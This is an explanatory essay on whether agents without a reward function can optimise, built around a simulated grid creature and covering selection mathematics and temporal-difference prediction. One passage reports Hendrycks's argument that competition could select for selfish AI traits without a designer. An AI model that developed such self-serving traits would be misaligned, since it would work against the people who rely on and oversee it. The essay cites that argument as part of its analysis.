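# Implicit preferences without a reward function: how selection can produce optimising behaviour

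## What it means to optimise without a written objective

Most artificial agents that learn by trial and error have a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to situations or actions and that designers use to train or direct the agent. For example, a chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Other artificial agents have no such rule. Researchers in artificial life, the field that studies lifelike behaviour in simulations, put simple programs with a few inborn responses into a simulated world. Programs that don't find enough energy run out, and those that last make imperfect copies of themselves. After many generations, the remaining programs may feed efficiently and avoid danger, and an observer will be tempted to say that they want to live. Whether anything in such a system optimises survival has two quick, contradictory answers in common use.

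One answer is that a system with no reward function optimises nothing. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, came close to saying this in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). He was criticising large language models, but his argument was general. He said the right action is the one that brings reward, so without a goal no action is better or worse than another, and a thing without goals is "just a behaving system".

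The opposite answer is that whatever survives selection is a survival maximiser. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that this holds for living things because natural selection eliminated the organisms that failed to survive, grow and reproduce, so the rest presumably have inborn values that aim at maximum fitness. Heylighen does not extend the claim to today's AI systems, because users select them for usefulness rather than survival. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies it to AI and argues that selfish traits can arise without a designer where competition selects for them, which would matter a good deal for safety.

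The word "objective" can refer to a goal in the designer's code, a bias in the process that filters variants, or an evaluation that the agent itself carries out. Both sides confuse these meanings. An agent may evaluate outcomes even if no goal is written in its code, so the missing goal is not enough to conclude that the system optimises nothing. Nor does a filter that favours survival necessarily produce an agent that pursues survival, as people assume when they call the system a survival maximiser.

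### What the reward does in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, observes the result, receives a reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the method depends on a user who defines the reward function to encourage some desired behaviour. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) write this function as r: O × A → ℝ, which assigns a real number to each observation-action pair. The agent's task is to maximise the expected sum of these numbers, often with later rewards given less weight.

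In Patel's interview, Sutton describes the standard agent as having four parts. A policy picks an action for the current situation. A value function predicts the long-run outcome, and the agent corrects its policy when that prediction rises or falls. A perception component identifies the current situation. A world model predicts what situation will follow an action, for example that a robot will feel a bump if it rolls forward.

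Without a reward, an agent's value function has nothing to predict, and its policy loses the signal that corrected it. The agent can still learn perception and a world model, because it learns them mostly from what happens next, not from how good the outcome was. It can therefore learn a great deal about its surroundings, but it has no use for that knowledge unless something other than reward provides one.

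An agent without a written reward function may still have goals. Researchers usually link goals to reward through Sutton's reward hypothesis, the proposal that any goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising an expected sum of reward. To determine when this holds, Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference ordering over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. They prove that an ordinary reward function can represent the ordering if and only if the ordering meets five conditions. Four come from standard utility theory, including the requirement that preferences not be circular. The fifth governs how strongly the agent still prefers one history to another when the same event is added to the start of both.

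This theorem starts from preferences and derives a reward function that describes them. An agent could therefore have orderly preferences even if its designers never wrote a reward function, and a mathematician could write one down afterwards. Bowling and colleagues treat separately the case in which the preferences belong to a designer and the agent only acts to satisfy them. The hypothesis therefore doesn't support the claim that an agent without a written reward function has no goal.

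### A creature on a grid

For example, a small simulated creature might live on a square grid. Some cells hold food, whose smell fades with distance. Some cells occasionally turn hot, and a light comes on shortly before they do. Every step uses energy, food restores it and heat drains it. The creature dies when its energy reaches zero. When its energy passes a fixed level, it copies itself, and the copy inherits its settings with small random errors. These settings include how sharply it turns towards a smell and how far it backs away from heat.

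The newborn creature has two reflexes, which are inborn, fixed responses to stimuli. It moves towards the smell of food and withdraws from heat. It has no inborn response to the light. It also has no world model, since nothing in it predicts where a step north would lead. A later version might learn that heat tends to follow the light, but this would still not be a world model as defined above, because the prediction does not depend on what the creature does.

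*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) formalises worlds like this as ecological games. The definition starts from a stochastic game, a common model of several agents in a shared world. A stochastic game has sets of agents, states and actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probabilities of the next state from the present state and everyone's actions. An ecological game removes the reward function and adds a population function, Γ(s), which lists the agents alive in state s and their parents. Γ records births and deaths without scoring the agents. In the paper's grid world, an agent that has gathered enough resources can produce a child, the child's neural network is a randomly altered copy of its parent's, and behaviour changes in no other way.

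### Where an objective can sit

A designed objective is any goal that a designer has written down for the system. It can be a reward function or a fitness function, which is a rule an experimenter writes to score individuals and decide which of them reproduce. If somebody ranked the creatures every thousand steps by food eaten and copied only the top ten, food eaten would be the fitness function. This is normal practice in evolutionary computing. As Eiben and Smith describe it in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* (2015), the programmer defines a measure of quality, and individuals are selected using only that measure.

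Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, compare evolutionary computing with self-replication. In evolutionary computing, the program creates a random population, scores every member, selects members based on their scores, varies them and repeats the process. Self-replication begins with one or more organisms and a condition that each must meet or cease to exist. Selection then happens only because organisms that last longer tend to copy themselves more often, and no step computes a score.

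The creature on the grid belongs with the self-replicators, but its designer still influenced the outcome by deciding that food restores energy and heat drains it. Schmidgall and Hays openly use this freedom. In one of their worlds, a simulated running robot gains energy only by moving forward, so a task that used to be in a reward function is now in the robot's metabolism. Bejjani and colleagues wanted to see which behaviours would emerge, not to find a single high-performing policy. "No reward function" therefore covers a range of cases, and in some of them the designer has only moved the goal from the reward function into the rules for gaining and losing energy.

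The process that filters variants can favour some of them whether or not a designer intended it. Selection is the change in a population that results when inherited differences affect how many copies individuals leave. If creatures that back two cells away from heat leave more copies than creatures that back away one, the two-cell kind becomes more common. An individual's fitness is the expected number of copies or offspring it contributes to the next generation. A creature expected to leave 1.2 copies has a fitness of 1.2, even if nobody computes it.

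The word "fitness" is confusing here because programmers use it for the score. Lichocki, Keller and Floreano (2012) warned biologists who work with evolutionary algorithms about this difference in meaning in *Differences in the Concept of Fitness Between Artificial Evolution and Natural Selection*. An evolutionary algorithm computes the score first and uses it to decide who gets copied, whereas on the creature's grid nothing is scored and fitness is only a summary of the copying. Selection also doesn't always favour what is best for each individual. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) show that when all members of a lineage face the same uncertain conditions, the lineage can grow fastest with a mixture of behaviours that lowers each member's own chance of success.

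Heylighen takes the idea of a vicarious selector from Donald Campbell, the founder of evolutionary epistemology. A vicarious selector is an inner mechanism that stops a bad action before natural selection eliminates the animal. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might have killed it. Taste is an imperfect proxy for danger, since some sweet fruit is poisonous. Heylighen says that these mechanisms act locally and that the organism never combines them into one overall utility. This is hard to reconcile with the talk of values that aim at maximum fitness. A filter that removes failures would leave a collection of these partial checks, each of which helped some ancestor. The claim that the organism also has an inner quantity representing fitness would need separate evidence.

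Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) points out that selecting agents for X does not by itself produce agents that optimise X. Evolution, for example, selected for the spread of an organism's genes, including through relatives, but did not produce organisms that optimise that quantity. Selecting for X selects equally for whatever reliably accompanies X. If the goal in a training task is also the only red object, selecting agents for reaching the goal also selects them for reaching red things. On the grid, copying is correlated with energy, energy with food, and food with its smell. A creature that follows smells therefore survives selection about as well as one that somehow calculated its expected offspring, and it needs a far simpler mechanism.

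Turner was writing mainly about reinforcement learning, where the training objective can also differ from what the agent pursues. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those may concern picking up litter or reaching a door, not reward. So a written objective doesn't determine what the agent pursues, and neither does the lack of one.

### Three questions about the creature

Selection favours inherited settings that leave more copies of themselves on this particular grid. A setting that makes creatures follow smells is favoured as long as smells lead to food. Watching one creature for one lifetime won't reveal which settings are favoured, because that depends on how the population changes over generations.

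An observer could predict most of the creature's moves by assuming that it maximises its energy. Behaviour is called as-if optimisation when one can predict it well by assuming that the agent maximises something, whatever happens inside the agent. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines a formal version from MacDermott and colleagues, in which a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the degree that one can predict it well by assuming that the agent optimises that function. In the paper's running example, a mouse moves through a grid with cheese. Random steps get the lowest score, and steps that are uniquely the best get the highest.

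Rajcic and Søgaard object that too much depends on how the observer describes the goal, and conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure. A mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. The creature raises the same difficulty, because "maximises smell", "maximises energy" and "maximises copies" predict nearly the same moves wherever smell leads to food. The cheese example alone does not support their conclusion, since an experimenter can change the grid, put out a smell with no food behind it, and see which description fails. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds the precaution of judging behaviour against the agent's beliefs as well as the facts. Otherwise, a creature with a faulty map would look aimless as it walked steadily to where the map placed the food.

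An implicit preference is a stable tendency to bring about some outcomes over others without any component of the agent stating them as a goal. The creature prefers cool cells to hot ones in this sense if it keeps ending up in cool cells from many starting points and on many layouts, although no line of its program mentions staying cool. Even Sutton has defended a standard for having a goal that makes no reference to a reward function, and the creature would meet it. According to Andy Matuschak's notes on Sutton's essay *The Definition of Intelligence* (2016), Sutton follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett and holds that a system has a goal when treating it as having one helps an observer understand its behaviour.

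The creature compares the smell on neighbouring cells and moves to the cell where it is strongest. If its own cell is hot, it backs off. It also checks its energy against the level needed for copying. No variable in it stands for survival or for offspring. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) makes this point with digital creatures whose fitness function counted small blocks caught and large blocks avoided. "It tries to catch the small ones and avoid the large ones" perfectly describes a creature that has mastered the task, but it also just restates the experimenter's rule. One has to examine the creature's network of at most eight elements to find out whether the description matches anything in it.

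The light on the grid shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose leaving a cell when the light comes on saves more energy than it uses. Selection would then favour any creature that did so, if a copying error or some capacity to learn ever produced one. But the newborn creature stays until the heat arrives, and nothing inside it connects the light with heat.

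## How selection favours some behaviours when nobody scores them

Suppose some creatures on the grid inherit the reflex to withdraw from heat and others don't. Those that withdraw leave 0.9 copies on average before they die. Those that stay put leave 0.8, because heat more often kills them before they can copy themselves. Nothing on the grid computes these two numbers, but they are enough to predict how common the reflex will become.

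### The replicator equation

Take n creatures of one type with fitness w, in a population of N creatures whose mean fitness is w̄. The next generation will contain nw creatures of that type and Nw̄ creatures overall. If p is the type's present share, n/N, and p′ is its share in the next generation, dividing one number by the other gives

p′ = p w / w̄

Biologists call this the discrete replicator equation. A type becomes more common when its fitness is above the population's mean and rarer when it is below.

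If withdrawers start at 1% of the population, mean fitness is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.801. Their share in the next generation is 0.009/0.801, or about 1.12%. Their odds, meaning the number of withdrawers for each creature of the other type, are easier to follow because the mean cancels out. The odds start at 1 to 99, and each generation multiplies them by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. Withdrawers are still under 10% after 20 generations, but they pass half at about generation 40 and 99% at about generation 79.

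These figures are only shares of a population that is shrinking, because both fitnesses are below 1. A population of 10,000 creatures would fall to about three by generation 40. If extra food doubled both fitnesses, the population would grow, but the withdrawers' share in each generation would be the same as before. So selection can make a population better at avoiding heat while the population dies out.

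### The Price equation

Many inherited settings vary by degree, such as how many cells a creature backs away from heat. The geneticist George Price found an equation for the average of any measurable trait z:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

The left side is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The first term on the right is the part due to selection. It contains Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive when creatures with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The second term covers transmission, including copying errors. Here Δz is the difference between a creature's own trait and the average trait of its copies, and E is an average over all parents. Dividing by w̄ turns numbers of copies into shares.

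To check the equation, let z be 1 for a withdrawer and 0 for any other creature, so that the average of z is the withdrawers' share. When that share is 0.5, mean fitness is 0.85. The average of the product wz is 0.45, and the product of the averages of w and z is 0.425, so the covariance is 0.025. With perfect copying the second term is zero, and the share rises by 0.025/0.85, or about 0.029, to about 0.529. The replicator equation gives the same new share, 0.45/0.85.

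Now suppose that 2% of the withdrawers' copies lack the reflex. The transmission term becomes −0.009/0.85, or about −0.011, and the share rises by only 0.019. The equation holds whatever the cause of the differences in fitness. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives it by rearranging the definition of a change in an average. It can be used to account for a change, but not to find out why withdrawers leave more copies.

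### Survival against reproduction

Withdrawing from heat keeps a creature alive and also increases its number of copies, so this example can't show which of the two selection favours. Suppose two types breed once a season, but one leaves three offspring and dies, while the other leaves one offspring every season and never dies. If all the offspring survive, the first type triples each season, and the second doubles because each parent survives alongside its offspring. If they start in equal numbers, after ten seasons there are 59,049 of the short-lived type for every 1,024 of the immortal type, which is then under 2% of the population.

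The ecologist Lamont Cole reached a general version of this result in 1954. As Hughes (2017) recounts in *Between semelparity and iteroparity*, Cole calculated that a species that breeds once and dies would gain no more from becoming perennial than from adding one individual to its average litter. By this calculation, having two offspring and then dying is as advantageous as having one and living forever. This was puzzling because one extra offspring seems a small increase to make up for dying, yet few animals breed only once. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez (2026), in *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, found reports of single breeding in about 5,000 of the one million named animal species, or 0.5%.

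Charnov and Schaffer resolved the puzzle by giving young and adults different chances of survival. If only one newborn in ten lives to breed, the type that leaves three offspring and then dies multiplies by 0.3 each season, while the immortal type multiplies by 1.1. The short-lived type would need eleven offspring to match that. Selection favours long life when an adult is much more likely than a newborn to survive to the next season.

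Selection has favoured an early death in some species. In some dasyurids, a family of carnivorous marsupials, males begin a long bout of mating at maturity, without eating or sleeping. Their immune systems then collapse, and all the males in a population die at about eleven and a half months. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez attribute this to competition between males to father the young, which favours an all-out effort even where the surroundings are not unusually dangerous. Where females also breed only once, the researchers' comparisons between species support the explanation based on adult and juvenile survival.

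The same can happen on the grid. If copying takes little energy and newborns easily find food, a creature that spends all its energy on copies may displace one that saves some for itself. Removing the reward function and letting creatures copy themselves therefore does not necessarily select for long life.

### When selection does not climb

Biologists often picture selection as a climb up a landscape whose height is mean fitness, an image from the geneticist Sewall Wright. The picture is accurate only under conditions that often don't hold. It fits the heat reflex, where mean fitness rises from 0.801 towards 0.9 as withdrawers take over.

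The differences in behaviour must be heritable. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, rewrites the selection term as the variance in the inherited part of a trait, multiplied by the slope of fitness against that part. If either is zero, natural selection changes nothing. Suppose whether a creature withdraws depends only on the cell where it was born, and each new copy has an even chance of being a withdrawer. Withdrawers leave more copies, so the covariance term of the Price equation is still 0.029 when they are half the population. But only half of any creature's copies withdraw, whether or not the creature itself does. The transmission term is therefore −0.029, which cancels the covariance term, and the share of withdrawers stays at 50% indefinitely.

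Frequent copying errors can also undo an advantage. Suppose a fraction μ of the withdrawers' copies lose the reflex and no copies gain it. The withdrawers' share then settles at 1 − 9μ, which is 82% for an error rate of 2% and 55% for a rate of 5%. If the error rate exceeds one in nine, the reflex disappears, even though each withdrawer still leaves more copies than its rivals. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) treats the general case with the quasispecies equation, a model that combines selection with mutation. If each type's fitness stays constant, the change in mean fitness splits exactly into a selection part, which is never negative, and a mutation part, which is negative when most errors do harm. Mean fitness falls whenever the mutation part outweighs the selection part.

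In small populations chance matters too. Biologists call random changes in the shares of types drift, and a standard model of it is the Moran process, which Miller-Dickson, Rose and colleagues (2023) use in *Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm*. The population stays at N creatures. At each step one creature copies itself, with the fitter type more likely to do so, and then one of the others dies at random, whatever its fitness. If withdrawers are r times as fit as the rest, a step that adds a withdrawer is always r times as likely as a step that removes one. From this it follows that the descendants of a single withdrawer take over the whole population with probability

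(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/rᴺ)

With r = 1.125 and a large population, the chance of taking over is one in nine, so a new and useful reflex disappears by bad luck eight times out of nine. In a population of ten, its chance is 16%, which is not much better than the 10% for a variant that makes no difference. A harmful variant, with fitness 0.8 against 0.9, takes over a population that small about 6% of the time, but almost never one of a thousand. The prediction of a majority by generation 40 holds only if the first 1% is many creatures.

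Selection can also lower mean fitness by itself, with perfect copying and no bad luck. This happens when a creature's fitness depends on what the others do. Suppose that creatures meet in random pairs at patches of food, and that some share while others grab. Each creature's fitness depends on its own type and on the type it meets:

| | Meets a sharer | Meets a grabber |
|---|---|---|
| Sharer | 1.2 | 0.8 |
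| Grabber | 1.4 | 1.0 |

A grabber's fitness is 0.2 higher than a sharer's whichever type it meets, so grabbers become more common in every generation. If grabbers make up a fraction q of the population, mean fitness is 1.2 − 0.2q, which falls from 1.2 when everyone shares to 1.0 when everyone grabs. If every number in the table were 0.1 lower, a population of sharers would grow by 10% a generation and a population of grabbers would shrink by 10%, and selection would still replace the sharers with grabbers.

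In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch reviews more than 50 years of evolutionary models in which fitness depends on how common each type is, and concludes that mean fitness does not reliably rise and is rarely at a maximum when the population stops changing. In some of these models, the population settles where mean fitness is at a minimum.

### What Fisher's theorem establishes

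The best-known argument that selection optimises something is the geneticist Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" of 1930. According to the theorem, the increase in mean fitness due to natural selection equals the genetic variance in fitness. For creatures that copy themselves whole, this increase is Var(w)/w̄ in the notation used here. Since a variance is never negative, many biologists took the theorem to mean that populations always become fitter. As *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* recounts, population geneticists later showed that mean fitness can fall. This can happen when fitness depends on others in the way it does in the food game, or when recombination, the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, breaks up combinations that worked well together.

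In 1972 Price showed that the theorem is correct but covers only part of the change in mean fitness. In the food game, when half the creatures grab, grabbers have a fitness of 1.2 and sharers 1.0. The mean is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01, so Fisher's increase is 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009. This is how much mean fitness would rise if each type kept its present fitness while the grabbers' share went from 50% to 54.5%. But with more grabbers around, the fitness of both types drops by about 0.018, so mean fitness falls by about 0.009 overall.

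Gardner follows Fisher in attributing the gain to selection and the loss to a deteriorating environment, here the social environment. Divided this way, the theorem correctly predicts which behaviour will spread, because the traits of fitter individuals spread. Birch replies that selection also caused the deterioration by making grabbers more common, so its effect on the population includes the loss as well as the gain. This objection is decisive when the question is whether selection makes a population better off.

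### Selection as a learning algorithm

Even if selection has no general tendency to raise mean fitness, it might still count as a way of learning about the environment. The replicator equation becomes Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs, if we treat each type as a hypothesis, its share as the probability someone gives the hypothesis before seeing some evidence, and its fitness as the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. For example, suppose a hypothesis starts at 1%, and the evidence has a probability of 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.8 if the alternative is. The hypothesis then rises to 1.12%, as the withdrawers' share did.

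Harper, in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009), and Shalizi, in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), noticed this independently. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) builds on it, using the logarithm of the odds as the natural scale. On this scale, the withdrawers' position rises by about 0.118 every generation, as if an equally strong piece of evidence arrived each time. The paper also cites earlier proofs that the same equations describe agents learning separately by trial and error, so the mathematics is the same whether types spread by inheritance or one agent repeats what worked.

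Iacovacci points out that the match with Bayesian updating covers only selection in infinite populations and breaks down when copying errors occur, because Bayes' theorem has no counterpart to mutation. The food game doesn't fit either, because a grabber's fitness depends on how many other grabbers there are, whereas the probability of evidence under a hypothesis doesn't depend on how many people believe it. Shalizi claimed that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation. This makes updating a special case of proportional growth, but it doesn't imply that a growing population holds beliefs.

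Iacovacci proposes instead to treat each mutation as a natural experiment. A mutant differs from its parent in only one setting, so the difference in their fitness measures the effect of that change. This requires a constant environment and individuals whose fitness doesn't depend on one another. The heat reflex could meet those conditions, but the food game cannot. Even then, a single mutant is a weak test, because a useful mutation usually disappears by chance.

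Frank goes further and puts selection in the same form as the methods that engineers use to train neural networks. The formula is

Δθ̄ = Mf + b + ξ

θ̄ is the average of one or more traits or parameters. The force f is the slope of fitness, or of some other measure of performance, against the trait. M rescales the force. In natural selection, M is the variance of the trait in the population, or a table of variances and covariances if there are several traits. The bias b covers other systematic changes, such as copying errors that tend in one direction, and ξ is random noise. When half the creatures withdraw from heat, the variance of the trait is 0.25 and the slope of relative fitness is 0.1/0.85, or about 0.118. Multiplying them gives 0.029, the same change as before. In gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, f is the slope of a performance measure with respect to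 the network's parameters. Newton's method and Bayesian updating also fit the formula, with other choices of M and b.

Frank presents this as a mathematical structure rather than a hypothesis that data could refute. A formula that covers so many processes can't show that all of them pursue something. In gradient descent, an engineer chooses the measure of performance and a program calculates its slope. For the creatures, fitness is whatever set of numbers describes the births and deaths that occurred, and the slope is a statistic an observer could work out afterwards. The common form therefore doesn't show that selection has an objective, but it does explain why selection without one can improve a trait much as training does.

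Miller-Dickson and colleagues compared natural selection with Bayesian inference as ways of learning which of two types is fitter. They simulated a Moran process with 1,000 individuals, in which one type was twice as fit as the other, and treated the fitter type's share of the population as the population's confidence that this type was better. For comparison, a program chose the population mix at each step that would make the next birth and death most informative, then updated its estimate using Bayes' theorem. Over 12,000 runs, the program reached high confidence after about 100 steps and the population after about 10,000, but the population's confidence varied much less from run to run. Counting steps makes selection look slow, because each step is a single birth and 10,000 steps are only about ten generations. The program could also choose any mix at each step, whereas a real population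 has to continue from its present one.

### Organisms as maximising agents

Biologists who study animal behaviour often ask what an animal would do if it were trying to maximise its fitness, without working through equations. Alan Grafen set out to justify this habit mathematically in a project called formal Darwinism. He argues in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* that a precise analogy between an evolving individual and a maximising agent would give Darwin's central argument a modern form. Grafen (2002), in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program*, connects the Price equation to an optimisation programme, which is a set of available options and a quantity to maximise.

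Grafen measures how well an individual does by its expected fitness relative to the population's mean. He proves that if every individual already takes the best available option, there are no fitness differences for selection to act on, and no option missing from the population would spread if it appeared. The converse also holds. If individuals differ in how well they do, the frequency of every gene changes by its covariance with this measure.

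These results need strong assumptions. As Birch explains, Grafen's framework leaves out mutation and assumes that all individuals face the same options. The 2002 version also excludes social interactions and any dependence of fitness on how common each type is. Birch adds that a population of optimal individuals need not be stable. If animals with one copy each of gene versions A and B do best, and every animal has this combination, only half of their offspring will have it after one round of random mating. Organisms that clone themselves avoid this problem, but they still mutate, and their fitness can still depend on others. Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, doubts that populations with this kind of dependence maximise anything closely related to fitness.

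One reply to that objection is to count the present mix of types as part of each individual's environment. By that standard, once every creature in the food game grabs, each is doing the best it can given what the others do, but mean fitness is at its lowest. So "each individual maximises its fitness" can be true of a population that selection has made worse off.

The quantity also has to change when relatives interact. On the grid, a new copy appears near its parent, so neighbours often share settings. Suppose a creature that leaves food for a neighbour lowers its own fitness by 0.05 and raises the neighbour's by 0.2. Under Hamilton's rule, which Gardner derives from the Price equation, the behaviour spreads if the neighbour's gain multiplied by relatedness exceeds the creature's loss. Relatedness here measures how strongly the neighbours' inherited traits are associated. At a relatedness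 of 0.5, the behaviour spreads even though it harms the creature that performs it.

Biologists therefore use inclusive fitness, which counts the effects of an individual's own actions on its offspring and on those of its relatives, weighted by relatedness. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* argues that organisms must fully control any quantity that selection is supposed to maximise, and that selection must favour genes that increase it. A popular version of inclusive fitness, which adds relatives' offspring to all of an individual's own, meets neither condition, partly because it includes offspring that exist only because of another individual's help. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept that no fully general proof exists even for the correct version, but defend it as an approximation without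 which biologists could hardly study social behaviour.

The philosopher Samir Okasha is more cautious in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). According to Wilson's review of the book, Okasha finds no theoretical guarantee that selection maximises fitness, so biologists have to show that it has come close for particular traits. Okasha also distinguishes treating an evolved organism as an agent, which is often justified, from treating natural selection itself as one, which tends to cause confusion. Treating an organism as an agent requires "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, the organism's fitness.

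*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) gives examples where this unity is only partial. A liver fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The climbing helps the fluke, which needs to get into a sheep, while the ant's foraging still helps the ant. In some fruit flies, genes on the X chromosome destroy sperm that carry a Y chromosome. These genes spread even though they reduce the fly's sperm supply. A biologist who treated either animal as a single agent with one goal would misunderstand it.

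Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees, in people as well as in flies, so the condition doesn't settle exactly when to give up the analogy. *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (Gardner, 2019), a reply to the book, defends the analogy as useful. Biologists need an agent and a goal to work out the best version of a trait, and they can then test that prediction without believing that real traits are perfect. This is a good defence of the method, but the predictions will only be good if the biologist picks the right agent, and Okasha's examples show how that choice can go wrong. The creature on the grid is an easy case because it passes on all its settings together and has no parasites, so no part of it can gain copies at the expense of the rest.

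Even a successful analogy does not show what mechanism produces the behaviour. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and a biologist may say they do this because they want the queen's offspring raised instead. Okasha notes that the bee has no such desire and is acting on hormonal impulses. The supposed goal describes the behaviour's evolutionary function rather than the mechanism inside the bee.

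## How learned predictions turn reflexes into anticipation

The creature on the grid withdraws from heat only after the heat has begun to drain its energy. Every reflex has this weakness, because the event it protects against also triggers it. Porr and Wörgötter (2003), in *Isotropic Sequence Order Learning*, give the example of a hot surface. Someone who touches it pulls back after the pain starts, but could have avoided the pain by responding to the warmth the surface gives off. On the grid, the light could serve as a similar warning. The creature would have to learn that heat follows the light and have some way to act on what it had learned, and it can do both without a reward function.

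### Predicting the heat

One way to learn the connection is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton introduced in 1988. It corrects each prediction by comparing it with the next one. Let Cₜ be 1 if the creature's cell is hot at step t and 0 if it is not, and let V(s) be the creature's prediction of heat in situation s. At every step, the creature makes the change

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α[Cₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]

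The discount γ, a number below 1, makes distant heat count for less than near heat. The learning rate α sets the size of each correction. The expression in square brackets is the temporal-difference error. It is positive when the present heat plus the discounted next prediction is more than V(sₜ), and negative when the sum is less.

In reinforcement learning, a reward takes the place of Cₜ, and V is the value function that helps to correct the policy. But the formula works for any signal. *Continually Learned Pavlovian Signalling Without Forgetting for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Control* (2023) applies it to physical contact, which a robot arm learned to predict during each trial, with no training beforehand. In the creature, V only forecasts a sensor reading, and the creature would learn it the same way if heat were good for it.

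Suppose the light comes on three steps before a cell turns hot, the heat lasts one step, and the creature can tell how long the light has been on. Assume for now that the heat arrives whatever the creature does. The first time, only the prediction for the hot step rises. The next time, the prediction for the step before it rises too, and so on back to the moment when the light comes on. With a discount of 0.8, the predictions settle at 1 during the heat, 0.8 one step before, 0.8² = 0.64 two steps before and 0.8³ = 0.512 three steps before. Many textbooks use the next step's signal in the formula instead of the current step's, which moves each value one step earlier.

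### From prediction to response

A forecast changes nothing until something connects it to movement. In 2014, Joseph Modayil and Richard Sutton proposed a very simple connection called Pavlovian control, after Ivan Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at the sound of a bell that came before food. Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *The Frost Hollow Experiments*, describe the rule. The agent makes a fixed response if a stimulus is present or if its prediction of that stimulus exceeds a threshold τ, and otherwise does something else. For the creature, this becomes

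withdraw if Cₜ = 1 or V(sₜ) > τ; otherwise carry on

With a threshold of 0.6, the creature withdraws two steps before the heat, when its prediction is 0.64, but not three steps before, when the prediction is 0.512. The withdrawal is the same inborn movement as before and the threshold is fixed, so learning has changed only the timing. As Pilarski and colleagues point out, this kind of learning involves neither rewards nor decisions.

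Modayil and Sutton tested the idea on a robot with limited sensors. According to *Examining the Use of Temporal-Difference Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta for Real-World Predictive Knowledge Architectures* (2019), the robot learned to predict collisions and took evasive action before they happened, which reduced the strain on its motors. Without the prediction, it could have responded only after a collision.

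The best threshold depends on how much warning the response needs and how accurate the predictions are. A threshold of 0.7 gives the creature one step of warning, and 0.5 gives it three. The prediction also combines how soon the heat will come with how likely it is. If heat follows the light four times out of five, the prediction one step before is 0.64, the same as for certain heat two steps away. If heat follows the light only half the time, the prediction never rises above 0.4 before the heat, so the creature never leaves early, even if a single burn would kill it. The creature has no mechanism for weighing the harm of a burn against a wasted step. But if the threshold is inherited, selection can lower it over generations in places where burns do serious harm.

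The creature also needs some record of time. If it sensed only whether the light was on, it couldn't distinguish the three steps before the heat. Its single prediction for all three would settle at about 0.57, below the threshold, so it would always stay until the heat arrived. Pilarski and colleagues studied this problem in the Frost Hollow, a test world where an agent collects occasional rewards and has to avoid a hazard that returns at intervals. A second agent learned only to predict the hazard, and sent a one-bit signal when its prediction crossed a fixed threshold. The first agent used rewards to learn how to respond to the signal. The researchers compared several ways of representing time and also paired the predicting agent with people in virtual reality. They showed that a fixed rule can quickly turn predictions into useful signals, but in these experiments a person or an agent with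 a reward function chose how to respond.

### Why successful avoidance fades

So far, the heat has arrived whatever the creature did. On the grid, however, the creature escapes the heat by withdrawing to a cool cell. The light has then come on and no heat has followed, so temporal-difference learning lowers the prediction. With a learning rate of 0.1, a creature that starts with fully learned predictions goes through the following encounters:

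| Encounter | Prediction two steps before | Prediction one step before | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.800 | Withdraws two steps before |
| 2 | 0.576 | 0.800 | Withdraws one step before |
| 3 | 0.582 | 0.720 | Withdraws one step before |
| 4 | 0.582 | 0.648 | Withdraws one step before |
| 5 | 0.575 | 0.583 | Stays and suffers a burn |

One successful escape ends the two-step warning, and after three more escapes the creature stays too long and is burned. The burn raises the one-step prediction just above the threshold, and the next escape lowers it again. Near the threshold, an escape lowers this prediction by about 0.06 and a burn raises it by only about 0.02, so in the long run the creature is burned nearly three times for every escape. The predictor is working correctly throughout, since a prediction of 0.6 one step ahead is accurate only if heat arrives three times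 out of four.

A creature that could escape from the start would do no better. With a small learning rate, it would never learn the two-step warning, because it would start leaving one step before the heat as soon as its prediction at that step passed 0.6.

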